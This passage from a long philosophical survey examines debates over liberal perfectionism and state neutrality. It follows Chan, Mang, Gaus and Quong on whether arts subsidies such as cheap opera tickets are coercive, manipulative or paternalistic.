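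Chan uses this solution against neutrality, concluding that Nagel's argument can "be turned into a defense of state perfectionism". If the wrestling fan can accept a procedure that sometimes builds roads he voted against, perhaps he can also accept one that sometimes funds operas he voted against. Chan reaches the same conclusion from Nagel's idea of negative responsibility, on which a state must answer for what it lets happen as well as for what it does. On this view, a council that could have saved the opera company but let it close must be able to justify that choice to the people who wanted an opera.

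Neutralists can reply that some decisions need a state more than others do. Nagel observes that a country must either have nuclear weapons or not, and either execute murderers or not, and that no citizen can settle these questions for himself. By contrast, residents who want an opera can form a society and pay for one. But Nagel says something similar about social provision, which voluntary groups can also organise, and few liberals conclude that the state should leave it to those groups.

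A procedure is also easier to accept when the stakes are modest and everyone can expect to win sometimes. A Protestant has good reason to refuse a majority vote on an official church, however fair the count. A wrestling fan who may pay £10 towards the opera this year and gain a sports hall the next has much less reason to refuse a vote on leisure grants. If opera lovers win every year, he has less reason to accept the procedure, but his complaint would then be about unfairness between groups, not the council's views on music.

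### Civility and the difference from comprehensive perfectionism

Chan's book *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014) applied this approach to Confucianism, which has a comprehensive doctrine of the good life. He wanted modern states to draw on Confucian values without asking citizens to accept Confucianism. *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society* (Mang 2017) identifies civility as Chan's main reason for this restraint. Chan understands civility as an attitude of citizens towards one another that shows concern for their common bond despite conflicting opinions and interests. It requires them to keep an open mind and to justify their views in ways that others can understand and accept.

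Chan's example is filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents. He thinks officials should not justify promoting it by saying that it is central to Confucianism, because they would be asking non-Confucians to accept the doctrine's authority. They would have to explain what is good about filial piety in terms that a Christian or an atheist could assess. Confucians might then win the argument for a particular policy, such as support for people who look after elderly parents, without gaining control of the state's whole outlook.

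The political theorist Sungmoon Kim objects that if civility matters this much, Chan should accept neutrality, because his demand for shared reasons looks much like Rawls's duty of civility. Mang answers that this depends on what civility is. Rawls holds that citizens do wrong to violate it, and he counts only political values, such as liberty and equal opportunity, as the right sort of reason. Chan counts any reason that does not depend on a comprehensive doctrine, which can include "music is good for people". This answer shows that the two views differ, but it also means Chan must deny that a citizen who rejects the claim about music suffers the same incivility as one who rejects the claim about Confucius.

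Steven Wall raised the opposite doubt in his review of the book, arguing that a comprehensive perfectionist need not be "rigid, uncivil, hostile to compromise and averse to pluralism". Confucians already value civility, so a state that followed the whole doctrine would have a Confucian reason not to force it on anyone. If so, moderate and comprehensive perfectionism would recommend much the same policies. Wall also doubted that values such as benevolence and righteousness have enough content to guide policy once they are detached from the doctrine that explains them.

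Mang replies that the two forms still differ in what they expect citizens to share. The comprehensive perfectionist may have an excellent theory of why civility matters, but citizens will not generally accept that theory or use it to justify their votes to one another. The comprehensive perfectionist might suggest that officials publish only the uncontroversial parts of the doctrine, but Mang finds it unclear how they could do so and notes that Rawls would reject such concealment. Moderate perfectionists, by contrast, do not need a complete philosophical defence of civility or friendship, as long as people with different doctrines can recognise good reasons for both.

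This answers Wall's doubt about justification, but not his doubt about results. Two councils might run the same opera house on the same budget, one because its members accept a complete theory of human flourishing and the other because its members think music is good for people. The difference may still matter for respect, because a resident could accept the second council's stated reason without adopting any such theory.

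Wall's worry about content has some force, and Mang shares part of it. Mang argues that filial piety, as Confucians understand it, is more than mutual respect and care for one's parents, and that people who do not already accept Confucianism have little reason to endorse the rest. He reports Chan's reply that people of different backgrounds can discuss, criticise and revise a Confucian value until they can share it, but he thinks it would be premature to promise that they will succeed. A council that values "aesthetic experience" has a related problem. Almost everyone can accept such a general phrase, but fewer people will agree as the council says more about why *Fidelio* deserves the money.

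### Gaus on shared values and different rankings

Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher, turned this difficulty into an argument against almost all perfectionist policies. Mang reconstructs it from two essays, published in 2003 and 2009. Gaus starts from the claim that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. Free and equal persons have no natural authority over one another, so a person who makes a moral demand on others must be able to justify it from the others' point of view. Gaus concludes that officials who use coercion may not favour some reasonable citizens' standards of value over those of others. He applies this to all political decisions because he thinks political power is always coercive.

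Larmore accepts a similar principle. Gaus's position is much more demanding because he also requires every rational and reflective citizen to have conclusive reason to accept the law or policy. A reason is conclusive if it remains decisive after the citizen has weighed everything on the other side.

Gaus gives the example of two smokers who both value health and pleasure and accept the medical evidence. One thinks that several more years of old age are worth more than a lifetime of cigarettes after dinner, and the other thinks the reverse. The second smoker has a reason to accept an anti-smoking policy, since it would improve her health, but not a conclusive one, because she cares more about the pleasure she would lose. Gaus infers that the state cannot justify the policy to both of them, and that most perfectionist policies fail in the same way, since people nearly always rank values differently.

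This is a serious problem for Chan, who admitted that people disagree about the relative weight of goods but did not think this damaged his view. Suppose a resident agrees that opera is good for people, herself included. The £10 that the council takes from her for the opera would have bought her lunch with a friend, which is also good for people. By taxing her, the council acts as if the opera mattered more, but her agreement that both are good does not settle whether it does.

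However, the argument seems to rule out too much. People also differ in how they rank safety against speed on the roads, or hospitals against schools, and hardly any budget would be acceptable if every citizen needed a conclusive reason for each item. Gaus offers an answer in a later book, *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), where he lets a fair procedure choose among the proposals that every reasonable person ranks above having no rule. Residents of a river town may disagree about how high to build a flood wall, but if they all prefer every proposed wall to no wall, a vote can decide the height. But the opera subsidy fails if even one reasonable resident would rather have no subsidy.

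The argument then depends on the comparison with doing nothing. Gaus can say that nobody coerces the resident by leaving her £10 alone. Chan's argument from negative responsibility suggests that the council must justify doing nothing too, and a critic could add that the law which makes the £10 hers is coercive. Gaus needs to show why the resident's existing holdings deserve this protection, because his rule lets a single dissenter block every shared project that she values less than her share of its cost. The rule resembles the near-unanimous vote in Rawls's exchange branch, but Rawls confined that vote to spending that justice doesn't require.

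Gaus's later theory also lets citizens rely on a wider range of reasons. In his thesis, Mang calls it a convergence model because it requires reasonable people to support the same policy, but not for the same reasons. One resident might support funding the opera for its music, another for the hotel trade, and a third because his daughter sings in the chorus. Gaus therefore came to allow perfectionist reasons in political argument, though Mang expects reasonable people will almost never converge on a perfectionist policy.

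Gaus's objection, like Nagel's, is to coercion. On his view, the resident has no complaint if she has not had to pay for the opera, or if the mayor only praises the singers.

### Mang's reply

Mang wrote his 2013 article largely to answer Gaus. He begins by weakening the judgments on which a state may rely. Chan's "human relationships contribute to the good life" may be false of some hermits, and "hard-drug addiction is seriously harmful" may be false of a few rock musicians who do their best work on drugs. Mang's state therefore claims only that relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". This is still a judgment about value rather than popular opinion, since it could be true even if most people denied it. Mang thinks nobody could reasonably doubt such judgments, and people can see that they are true without relying on a comprehensive doctrine.

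The qualification removes one kind of disagreement. John, the taxpayer who rightly believes that art has no value for him, can now agree with everything the state says about art. But Gaus's objection was that even a shared value would not give people conclusive reason for a policy, and John can still ask why other people's museums should matter more than his own plans for the money.

Mang then asks John to consider the state's policies together. Students who live in a college pay fees that cover many services, including workshops on job interviews. A student set on further study gets nothing from the workshops, but he would be wrong to conclude that the college has misused his fees, because they also pay for scholarships. Similarly, the hermit who gains nothing from policies that support relationships may gain more than most people from libraries or conservation. Mang calls this pluralistic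 promotion. He thinks that since every valuable life needs a variety of goods, a wide enough range of support need not be unfair to anyone.

Waldron and Thaddeus Metz had argued that a state cannot cure the unfairness of favouring one way of life by favouring others in turn, since it would be absurd to promote Christianity one year and Islam the next. Mang agrees about religions, because each typically implies that the others are false. But most agency and prudential goods are compatible, and a council that supports jazz does not imply that classical music is worthless. This answers the charge of absurdity well, but the charge of unfairness less completely. Suppose a package of libraries, choirs, playing fields and opera costs each of a town's 10,000 residents £30 a year, and is worth more than that to 9,500 of them. The other 500 would rather have spent the money on travel. A different package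 might have suited them, so Mang can truthfully say that no group had to lose, but they do lose under this one. He would offer compensation, such as a tax cut, to minorities if the state could not avoid treating them seriously unfairly, but people who merely prefer to travel may not qualify.

He also denies that the state needs a controversial ranking of values. Some goods, such as courage, have no serious rival, since nobody recommends cowardice as an alternative. Others do, as companionship has solitude. The state can support companionship because it matters to more people, without saying that it is better in itself or better for a hermit.

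Counting people in this way works when one good matters a great deal to many and the other matters to few, but it helps less with a limited budget. If £100,000 would give 3,000 residents slightly better choirs or 500 residents an opera company they would love, the council cannot compare the two gains without deciding how much each adds to a life. Mang, who is aware of such problems, would have the state support both Chinese and Western painting where people agree that both have value but disagree about which has more. Where some deny that postmodern art has any value, he would ask whether it does what makes other art valuable, such as giving insight into the human condition or challenging a society's dominant outlook. He suggests leaving decisions about amounts to independent bodies or private organisations that discuss them properly and do not rely too heavily on their own first judgments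 of artistic merit.

These suggestions are sensible, but they have a committee do the ranking instead of the council. If the committee's decision binds John, it must be because he has reason to accept the procedure, and Mang then agrees with Chan's use of Nagel. Gaus would say that John has such a reason only if he prefers every likely result to no policy.

Mang finally tries to fill this gap by arguing that the indirect coercion of taxation is justifiable when the state spends the money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way, and when each type of policy has "considerable and undeniable importance" for public welfare. He argues that John should not judge a policy only by what it does for him. The good that art does for others also gives John a reason to support it, but it does not give the state a reason to force him into art classes. Mang thinks that a country like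 Finland could probably satisfy both conditions and that an authoritarian and corrupt government could not.

The argument works better for some harmful pursuits than for others. Mang's main case is hard-drug addiction, which often destroys a person's health, relationships and ability to reason, so hardly anyone could reasonably rank the pleasure above the losses. The state need only assume that the losses outweigh the pleasure for a large majority. In a note, he extends the argument to heavy smoking and alcoholism. But Gaus's example does not depend on addiction or heavy use, and one could reasonably deny that most people who enjoy an occasional cigarette would be better off if they ranked health higher.

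So Mang does not meet Gaus's requirement. John can agree that art matters to most people and that the package is reasonably fair, and still put his own projects ahead of his neighbours' museums. When Mang says that John ought to give more weight to public welfare, he offers another ranking of values that a rational and reflective person might reject. Still, besides repeating that people share certain values, Mang gives John a reason to accept the tax that doesn't depend on what John gets from it. He also denies that respect for John gives him a veto over every use of the money. Liberals who support public spending that some reasonable people would prefer to do without must deny this too.

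In his later essay, Mang gave up the claim that nobody could reasonably reject the judgments perfectionists rely on. He did not follow Collis Tahzib, another perfectionist, who counts citizens as reasonable only if they accept the value of excellence. Mang now asks that the state's judgments be convincing, widely accepted, not highly controversial and independent of any comprehensive doctrine. The council can meet this standard when it claims that music is good for people, even if a few reasonable residents disagree. But it can no longer tell those residents that it acts only on reasons they could accept, the form of respect that Larmore, Nagel and Rawls had asked for.

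## Quong's case that subsidies manipulate and patronise, 2011

Nagel and Gaus objected to the force behind a tax for the opera, but in *Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong objected to the subsidy itself. He argued that a council that makes opera cheap so that more people will go is manipulating them, and that it can seldom explain why they need cheap tickets without implying that they are bad at running their own lives. Liberal perfectionists had offered the subsidy as a respectful alternative to the ban, but if Quong is right, it is disrespectful for much the same reasons. He also made a separate objection, that the state has no authority to promote good lives.

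### The dilemma for Raz

Quong aims the charge of manipulation at Raz. As his hypnosis example showed, Raz's point about prisons does not rule out more precise forms of interference. A more ordinary example would be an electronic tag that keeps a man out of the wrestling hall and has no other effect. If wrestling really were worthless, the man could not complain that the tag had taken away any good options.

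Raz therefore needs an objection to coercion that applies however precisely the coercion is targeted. Quong considers whether coercion is wrong because it expresses domination, shows disrespect, shows distrust of someone as a rational agent, or subjects his will to another person's. He argues that none of these explanations gives Raz what he needs. If the man loses only a worthless option, and choosing a worthless option has no value, it is unclear why Raz should think that the tag disrespects him. Subjection to another's will explains what is wrong with the tag, but Raz says that manipulation subjects people's wills in the same way, and Quong thinks that subsidies manipulate. So Raz must either give up the subsidies or accept some manipulation for people's own good. If he accepts it, he has no principled reason to refuse some coercion as well. Quong told Marshall that a consistent concern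 for autonomy permits either much less perfectionism than Raz assumes or much more illiberal interference.

Quong thinks other liberals who base their politics on autonomy face the same choice. He admits that somebody might devise a conception of autonomy under which coercion is wrong and subsidies are allowed, but he doubts it would be coherent and plausible.

Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, argues that responsibility can supply the general ban on coercion. On his account, a person lives autonomously only if her life goes as she has decided it should and she is responsible for that. Responsibility requires that she brought it about by her own free choices, and that it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it, or to leave her to bear the consequences. Colburn argues that successful coercion always reduces a person's responsibility for what she does. A state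 committed to autonomy therefore has a reason not to use the tag, however precise it is, because a man it keeps away from wrestling can take no credit for staying away.

This answers half of the dilemma well. It lets Raz rule out coercion without relying on what prisons are like, but it doesn't show that he may keep the subsidies. A woman who buys a cheap seat for *Fidelio* seems fully responsible for going, which helps Raz, but if the council manipulated her into buying it, she may be less responsible than she seems. Raz therefore has to show that the subsidy isn't manipulative. Colburn doesn't, because he would have the state promote autonomy and otherwise leave contested values alone.

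### Nozick's test and the price of a ticket

Quong takes his test for manipulation from the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion". As Billingham presents it, one person manipulates another when she deliberately changes his options to get him to make a particular choice, he would not otherwise have made that choice, and he preferred the options he had before.

The last condition separates threats from welcome offers. A gunman who demands a wallet and a shopkeeper who holds a sale both change people's options to get something from them. The gunman's victim would rather not have been threatened, but few customers feel that way about the sale.

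Quong argues that a subsidised opera ticket differs from the shopkeeper's sale because the council has to pay for the discount, so we should consider the tax and the subsidy together. A citizen who had all her money and faced full-price opera now has less money and faces cheaper opera. Quong thinks she would rather have kept the money, since she could have spent it on opera or on anything else. By putting her in the second situation, he writes, the government does "attempt to subject the will of citizens to its own perfectionist judgment".

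Whether citizens would in fact rather keep their money depends on how much they value what is subsidised. Suppose a town has 100 citizens and an opera house with 50 seats at £60 each. The council taxes every citizen £20 and uses the £2,000 to cut the price of every seat to £20. Twenty citizens were already buying tickets at £60. Another thirty value a ticket at between £20 and £60, so they stayed at home before and will go now. The other fifty value it at less than £20 and stay at home either way. If the thirty newcomers' valuations are evenly spread, the results are as follows.

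| Citizens | What a ticket is worth to them | Went before | Go now | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 regulars | £60 or more | Yes | Yes | Gain £20 |
| 15 keener newcomers | £40 to £60 | No | Yes | Gain up to £20 |
| 15 cooler newcomers | £20 to £40 | No | Yes | Lose up to £20 |
| 50 absentees | Less than £20 | No | No | Lose £20 |

A regular pays £20 in tax and saves £40 on her ticket. A newcomer pays £40 for the evening, counting the tax. If she values it at £50, she comes out £10 ahead. If she values it at £35, she ends up £5 worse off than if the council had done nothing. She still goes, because she pays the tax either way and would be £20 worse off if she stayed at home.

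Only the fifteen cooler newcomers meet both conditions that concern the citizen. The subsidy changes what they do, and they preferred their earlier options. The regulars would have gone anyway and are pleased to pay less. The keener newcomers have changed their behaviour but are pleased too. The absentees would like their £20 back, but the subsidy has not led them to do anything they would not have done. Their complaint, which Rawls made for them in 1971, is that they are paying for somebody else's entertainment.

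So Quong's claim about what citizens prefer is true of 65 people in this town and false of 35. That is a problem for a general argument that subsidies manipulate citizens. The problem would be worse if all thirty newcomers valued a ticket at more than £40, because then nobody in the town would meet the test.

Quong could defend part of his argument in two ways. First, he could point out that the 35 who gain do so at their neighbours' expense. Suppose the council instead returned each citizen's £20 as a voucher that only the opera house would accept. A regular would be no better off, since she would pay £20 in tax to save £20 on her seat. Someone who valued the evening at £50 would pay £40 at the door and go, but with the tax her night out would cost £60, so she would have preferred to keep her cash. The same would be true of every newcomer the voucher attracted. Quong is right that nobody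 gains by having her own money returned with conditions attached. In the original scheme, some people gain because the absentees help to pay for their seats. That may be unfair to the absentees, but it doesn't mean that the council has manipulated the people who gain.

He could also rely on the word "attempt". The council hoped to attract the absentees too, and a con man's trick can wrong a person even if she sees through it. If failed attempts count, all 65 citizens who lose by the scheme may have a complaint. But a trick is wrong partly because it works by deceiving people, and this council publishes its prices. The absentees know what it is offering and why, and have declined.

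The objection looks even weaker if a voluntary lottery funds the tickets, because nobody loses £20 in tax. The regulars save £40 each, all thirty newcomers get an evening they value at more than its price, and the absentees neither gain nor lose. Nobody prefers the options they had before the subsidy, so nobody meets Nozick's test. The same is true if the council uses the lottery money to pay people £20 to attend. Nozick's test therefore doesn't capture Waldron's complaint about that payment, since a person can welcome an incentive that distracts her from the merits of opera.

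Quong might reply that lottery proceeds are public money, and that the council should have shared them among the citizens. If each citizen was entitled to £20 from the fund, spending it on opera has the same effect as a tax. But this reply depends on whose money it was, and Raz and Quong disagree about that even when the money comes from taxes.

### The dispute over the starting point

Meeting Nozick's three conditions is not enough to make an act manipulative. Suppose a man has been parking in his neighbour's space, and she puts up a locking post so that he will use his own. She has deliberately changed his options to get him to do something he would not otherwise have done, and he preferred the old arrangement. Yet hardly anyone would accuse her of manipulating him, because the space was hers.

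Quong accepts such a restriction: he counts an intervention as manipulative only if the situation it changes was morally acceptable. Billingham reports that Quong makes this explicit in a reply to his critics, Quong (2014), *Liberalism without perfection*. In the case of subsidies, Quong assumes that citizens already have their just shares, so the council has changed a situation they were entitled to keep.

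The legal and political philosopher Matthew Kramer objected to this assumption in 2013, at a Cambridge conference on Quong's book. Billingham, who develops the objection, says the assumption begs the question against Raz. If citizens have not yet provided one another the range of options Raz thinks they owe, the earlier situation was not morally acceptable, and those who would have preferred to keep the money are like the man who would have preferred to keep his neighbour's parking space. Quong considers a similar reply in the book, but Billingham says Quong still assumes an acceptable starting point in his response.

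Kramer and Billingham seem to be right on this point, because Quong claimed that Raz's view was inconsistent, not just false. A critic who makes that charge has to test the view against its own premises, including its account of what people owe one another. Kramer later defended Raz against the charge in the article *One Cheer for Autonomy-centered Perfectionism*. He called it an "arm's-length" defence and praised Quong's book as highly impressive.

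However, the Razian reply covers only the money citizens owe. Suppose the townspeople could provide one another with an adequate range of options for £5 a head. Raz can then say that £5 of the £20 tax was never theirs to keep, but the remaining £15 comes out of their just shares on his view as well as Quong's. And if the opera house could have survived on its twenty regulars, the subsidy added nothing to the range of options.

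A perfectionist could extend this reply by claiming a broader duty. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, argues that the state is required, not just permitted, to promote the good life. If so, a town where people neglect the arts might fail in its duty to its citizens even though they have plenty of options, and the council could justify the whole £20. But neutralists will reject this argument because they deny that the state has any such duty. Raz's narrower duty is easier to defend, since many people who care nothing for opera would agree that nobody should have to live like the man in the pit.

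Under the narrower duty, the council has a reason to act only if people would lack good options without its help. Quong doubts that people would lack them once everyone has a fair share of resources, and his second objection starts from this doubt.

### Why citizens with fair shares would need help

Chan wrote in 2000 that the state is often needed to provide the conditions in which worthwhile lives can flourish. Quong asks why it is needed. In the interview with Marshall, he asks why citizens who each have a fair share of rights and resources won't pursue good options by themselves.

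The council has trouble justifying the subsidy. Suppose everyone in the town has a fair share, so all thirty newcomers could have afforded a £60 ticket but chose to spend the money on something else. One of them values an evening at the opera at £35. The council may think she is mistaken and that *Fidelio* would do far more for her than she realises. Or it may think she knows how good it would be for her but ends up in front of the television every Friday because she is tired and weak-willed. Either way, the council is acting because it expects her to use her share badly. It could avoid that judgment by accepting her valuation, but then it is using a £60 seat to give her £35 worth of enjoyment, when she could have had more from the money, and it has no obvious reason to do so.

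Quong calls the first two answers paternalistic. By his definition, one person acts paternalistically towards another if she tries to improve his welfare in some situation because of a negative judgment about his ability to advance it himself. The judgment may concern his rationality, willpower or management of his emotions. Quong thinks this captures what people mean when they complain of being treated like children. A parent chooses for a child because the child cannot yet choose well, and the paternalist takes the same attitude to an adult.

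The definition is about motives, so two councils could sell the same tickets at the same price and only one be paternalistic. A council that wants to fill its hotels isn't acting paternalistically, because it isn't trying to improve the lives of the residents who buy the tickets. A council that puts up posters to tell people what is on isn't acting paternalistically either, provided it assumes that they will make good use of the information. A council's motives will often be mixed, and Quong told Marshall that it is enough if the negative judgment is part of the reason for the act. But Sládeček (2024) observes in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* that many people with different reasons take part in passing a law, so it can be difficult to say whether the law is paternalistic.

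Quong's definition of paternalism doesn't require force, or even the loss of an option. Many philosophers had defined paternalism as limiting someone's liberty for his own good, but Quong rejects that definition because in some cases the paternalist gives someone more options. In one of his examples, which Billingham retells, a man has to finish a conference paper but is likely to watch football instead. His girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes the paper that day. He can still watch the match, and he now also has the chance of a dinner. But Quong thinks the offer is paternalistic because she made it expecting that he would otherwise give in to temptation.

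The dinner also shows how much the paternalism objection differs from the charge of manipulation. If the man is delighted with the offer, it is not manipulative by Nozick's test, but it may still be paternalistic, because paternalism does not depend on what he preferred. The same is true of the lottery-funded opera tickets. No citizen would have preferred to go without them, but if the council provides them because it thinks residents waste their evenings, it acts paternalistically on Quong's definition. Only the second of his two objections, paternalism, therefore applies when nobody has to pay.

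Quong makes a strong assumption that citizens have fair shares. Kulenović (2014), in *Defending perfectionism*, argues that liberal perfectionism is compatible with treating people as free and equal. Billingham cites him as a critic who thinks that Quong's assumption is unwarranted and that, without it, perfectionist policies are clearly not paternalistic. In a real town, some of the thirty newcomers would have stayed at home because they could not afford £60, and the council could help them without thinking that they manage their lives badly.

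That is a good reason to help them, but not yet a reason to give them opera tickets. The council could instead give each of them £40 in cash, to spend on *Fidelio* or on shoes if they need them. If the council insists on tickets, Quong can ask again why it doesn't trust people to decide what to do with the money. Billingham thinks that Quong largely succeeds in answering critics who appeal to injustice. But the assumption still matters, because Quong's question is most forceful in a society that has already given people what they are due, and no existing town has done that.

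### The argument from moral status

Even if the council is paternalistic, Quong must still explain what is wrong with that. According to Sládeček, Quong rejects two familiar explanations before offering his own.

Quong's objection to the subsidy doesn't depend on the idea, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that each person is the best judge of what is good for him. Quong thinks that this is often false. Other people sometimes know better than we do how to reach our goals, and even which goals are worth having, and psychologists and economists have documented many mistakes that people make about their own interests. On Quong's view, the council may be right that the woman who values *Fidelio* at £35 would love it, and still patronise her.

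The other explanation is that autonomous choice matters more than welfare, so we should respect even bad choices. Quong objects that if autonomy is so important, the state may sometimes have to interfere with people to protect their capacity for it. Sládeček notes that many activities could threaten that capacity, from hard drugs to fatty food and dangerous sports. Quong also objects that the supremacy of autonomy is a controversial view about how to live, and someone who enters a monastery to live in obedience may reasonably reject it. Quong wants an explanation that the monk could accept too.

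He finds it in Rawls's idea that citizens are free and equal because they have the two moral powers. Quong argues that a paternalist treats someone as if he lacked the second of these, the capacity for a conception of the good, at least for the moment. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which in slightly simplified form are these:

1. If one person acts paternalistically towards another, she makes a negative judgment about his rationality, willpower or management of his emotions.
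2. If she makes that judgment, she either denies that his moral status is equal to hers, or diminishes his moral status, or both.
3. It is wrong to deny that another person has equal moral status, and wrong to diminish his moral status.
4. So paternalism is presumptively wrong.

Premise 2 combines two versions of the argument. In the comparative version, the paternalist sets herself above the other person. Quong says the paternalist frequently believes that the other person "lacks the requisite judgment or willpower to make the right choice" but has no such doubts about herself. A clear case is a councillor who goes to the opera every week and votes for the subsidy because she thinks ordinary people will watch rubbish unless someone helps them.

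The non-comparative version applies even to a more modest councillor. Suppose he admits that he wastes his own evenings, and votes for the subsidy to get himself out of the house along with everybody else. He does not think he is better than his neighbours, but on Quong's view he still treats them as people who cannot effectively pursue their own good, and that is enough to diminish their status. Quong thinks most paternalistic acts are wrong in both ways.

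The argument depends on premise 2, which Turner and others reject. Everybody makes mistakes, and the council can notice that a man never gets round to booking tickets without thinking less of him as a citizen. Quong needs to show that acting on this observation, for the man's own sake, implies a judgment about his standing as a citizen. The comparison with children gives the premise its appeal. If an adult's friends quietly arranged his weekends because they thought he would waste them, he might well feel insulted, even if they were right and he enjoyed himself.

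Quong thinks that state paternalism is disrespectful in a further way, because it fails to distinguish between people. The girlfriend who offers the dinner knows one man and his weakness for football. The council makes a general policy, so it cannot tell the man who would love the opera but keeps forgetting to book from the woman who has seen *Fidelio* four times and dislikes it, and it treats both as needing encouragement. Quong therefore thinks that paternalism between individuals is more likely to be justified, all things considered, than paternalism by the state. Turner draws the opposite conclusion, that people have less to fear from a distant state than from someone who studies their personal failings.

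This complaint seems stronger against laws than against subsidies. A seat belt law applies equally to careful and careless drivers, whereas people can choose whether to use a discount. The woman who dislikes *Fidelio* can ignore it, and if lottery money pays for the tickets, it costs her nothing. She might still resent the thought behind the discount. But if the council thinks only that some residents neglect the opera, without knowing which, it is not obvious that the council has judged her.

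Quong holds that paternalism towards competent adults is presumptively wrong, but that sufficiently strong reasons can defeat the presumption. "I'm not an absolutist about this," he told Marshall. He doesn't apply the presumption at all to young children or to people with very serious mental disabilities, because they actually lack the effective ability to pursue a plan of life.

It is unclear whether the wrong remains when the presumption is defeated. Philosophers call an act prima facie wrong if it appears wrong until we look more closely, and pro tanto wrong if something really does count morally against it, even when other reasons justify it. Quong mostly uses the first term and says that he does not defend the stronger claim, but Turner points out that what Quong writes usually fits the second. Quong says that even when a policy is justified overall, we must weigh its benefits against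 "the substantial cost of denigrating citizens' moral status".

If the harm to citizens' status is substantial in every case, the presumption may count more heavily against mild policies than against severe ones. A seat belt law uses force, but it saves lives, which could easily outweigh an insult to drivers. Cheap opera tickets use no force, but a few more evenings at the opera are a much smaller benefit to set against the insult. A perfectionist will want to reply that the insult is smaller too, since nobody is likely to feel as demeaned by a discount as by a fine. Quong can grant that harms to status vary in size, but he would then have to say how large the harm of a discount is before he could conclude that the council should not offer it.

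### Public goods and the duties of justice

Quong allows that one kind of answer to his question insults nobody. Markets undersupply public goods even when everyone chooses perfectly rationally, so a state that provides them need not make any negative judgment about people's ability to pursue their own good.

One of his examples is the French bistro. Suppose a bistro makes a town square livelier, and 1,000 people who never eat there each get £2 worth of enjoyment a year from walking past it. The owner cannot charge them for the view. If he is £1,000 a year short and has to close, the passers-by together lose £2,000 worth of enjoyment a year, although nobody has made a mistake. The diners have spent what their meals were worth to them, and no passer-by could have saved the bistro alone. A tax of £1 each a year would keep it open and leave all 1,000 better off.

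The bistro subsidy avoids both of Quong's objections, since none of these people would rather have kept the pound. But it is less perfectionist than it first appears, because the council can justify it by pointing out that people enjoy the bistro, without claiming that bistros make life better. Rawls would have let the exchange branch pay for the bistro on the same grounds. The exception helps a perfectionist most when a good is worth having, whatever people would currently pay for it, and they cannot get it by acting separately.

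Quong thinks such cases are very rare. He lists what perfectionists usually want to subsidise, including the performing arts, galleries, parks, literature, sites of cultural significance, adult education and athletic events. He says most of these are excludable, meaning the provider can turn away people who do not pay, and rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for others. An opera house, for example, sells tickets, and two people cannot sit in the same seat. If too few people buy tickets at full price, Quong will say that the citizens have decided what opera is worth to them. Kramer and Billingham later argued that he had overlooked the benefits many of these goods bring to people who never pay for them.

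The idea that rational people may need the state also helps Quong answer an obvious objection. He wants the state to enforce justice, which might seem to insult citizens too, by implying that they would not be just without it. Quong replies that citizens with a perfectly good sense of justice would still need a state. Each may be willing to pay a fair share towards, say, relieving poverty, but they need assurance that others will pay too, and a way to coordinate. A tax for the poor therefore doesn't imply that anyone is deficient in justice, whereas a subsidy for the opera, in Quong's view, nearly always implies that someone is deficient in prudence. That contrast holds only if good lives, unlike just institutions, seldom depend on what citizens can achieve only together.

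## Replies to the charge of paternalism, 2012 to 2024

Most of Quong's critics accept his definition of paternalism as help that rests on a low opinion of someone's choices. Some of them deny that arts subsidies fit it. Others admit that many subsidies do, but deny that this wrongs anyone.

### Whether the subsidies are paternalistic at all

In a 2015 article, Matthew Kramer argued that Quong was mistaken to talk about citizens' capacities. A council that cuts the price of opera tickets has judged only what residents are disposed to do at a given price. A shopkeeper makes the same sort of judgment when she prices strawberries, and nobody thinks she has called her customers incompetent. Kramer added that incentives work precisely because people can reason about their own good, so a discount would be no use to someone who could not.

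Billingham thinks this misreads Quong, who uses "capacity" to mean roughly what Kramer means by "disposition". The man whose girlfriend offers him dinner is able to finish his conference paper, but she worries that he will probably watch the football instead. On Quong's definition, that worry is enough to make her offer paternalistic, provided she acts on it for his sake. The shopkeeper sets her prices for her own sake, so the definition does not apply to her. A closer comparison would be a greengrocer who sold fruit at a loss because she thought the neighbourhood ate too many crisps, and some of her customers might well find that patronising.

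Billingham is right about the definition, but his correction raises a problem for Quong's account of why paternalism is wrong. That account relies on the second moral power, a capacity that people can have while often failing to use it well. If the council judges only what residents tend to do on a Friday night, it may not be making any judgment about the capacity on which their equal status depends.

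Enes Kulenović tried other counterexamples at a symposium on Quong's book in Rijeka, Croatia, in June 2012. Quong's answers appeared with the papers in the Belgrade journal Filozofija i društvo (2014). One of Kulenović's cases was a state that promotes artistic or intellectual excellence for its own sake, whether or not anyone's life goes better as a result. Quong conceded that this is not paternalistic. For example, a council might commission an opera because it thinks the work's existence would be good in itself. This reasoning fits grants to composers quite well, but it doesn't fit cheap tickets, because their purpose is to get people to attend.

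Kulenović also suggested that public funding is a way for citizens to declare, as equals, that certain goods should be available to everyone and protected from the market. Quong replied that the funding would be necessary only if the state expected these goods to be scarce or expensive once citizens had spent their fair shares as they liked, and he treated that expectation as a negative judgment about their choices. He admitted that a state could fund these goods only to make that declaration, without aiming to improve anyone's life, but he doubted that many perfectionists want that. Kulenović complained that a neutral state turns citizens into consumers who can express their values only by what they buy. Quong found this exaggerated, since citizens would still argue about justice and the common good but leave each person to decide which pursuits are worthwhile.

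Quong moves too quickly from the expected shortage to a negative judgment. A council can predict that a museum will close without assuming that anybody has chosen badly, if the museum is in the same position as Quong's French bistro and benefits people who never pay for it.

### How many subsidies the public-goods reply saves

Kramer thinks that many more subsidies resemble the bistro case than Quong allowed. His example is a government-funded festival with free entry. If the aim were to give people an enjoyable day, the organisers could sell tickets, and a government that funded the festival because too few people would buy them would be acting paternalistically. But the aim might be to build solidarity and a justified sense of fellowship among residents. Kramer argues that an entry charge would defeat this aim, because people would meet as fellow customers rather than fellow citizens. No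 resident can buy this good for herself, however wisely she chooses, so the government can provide it without holding a low opinion of anyone.

The point about entry charges is doubtful as a general rule, since football crowds pay to get in and often feel a good deal of fellowship. Still, a charge would keep some residents away from an event meant for all of them, and Kramer's argument requires only some cases of this kind.

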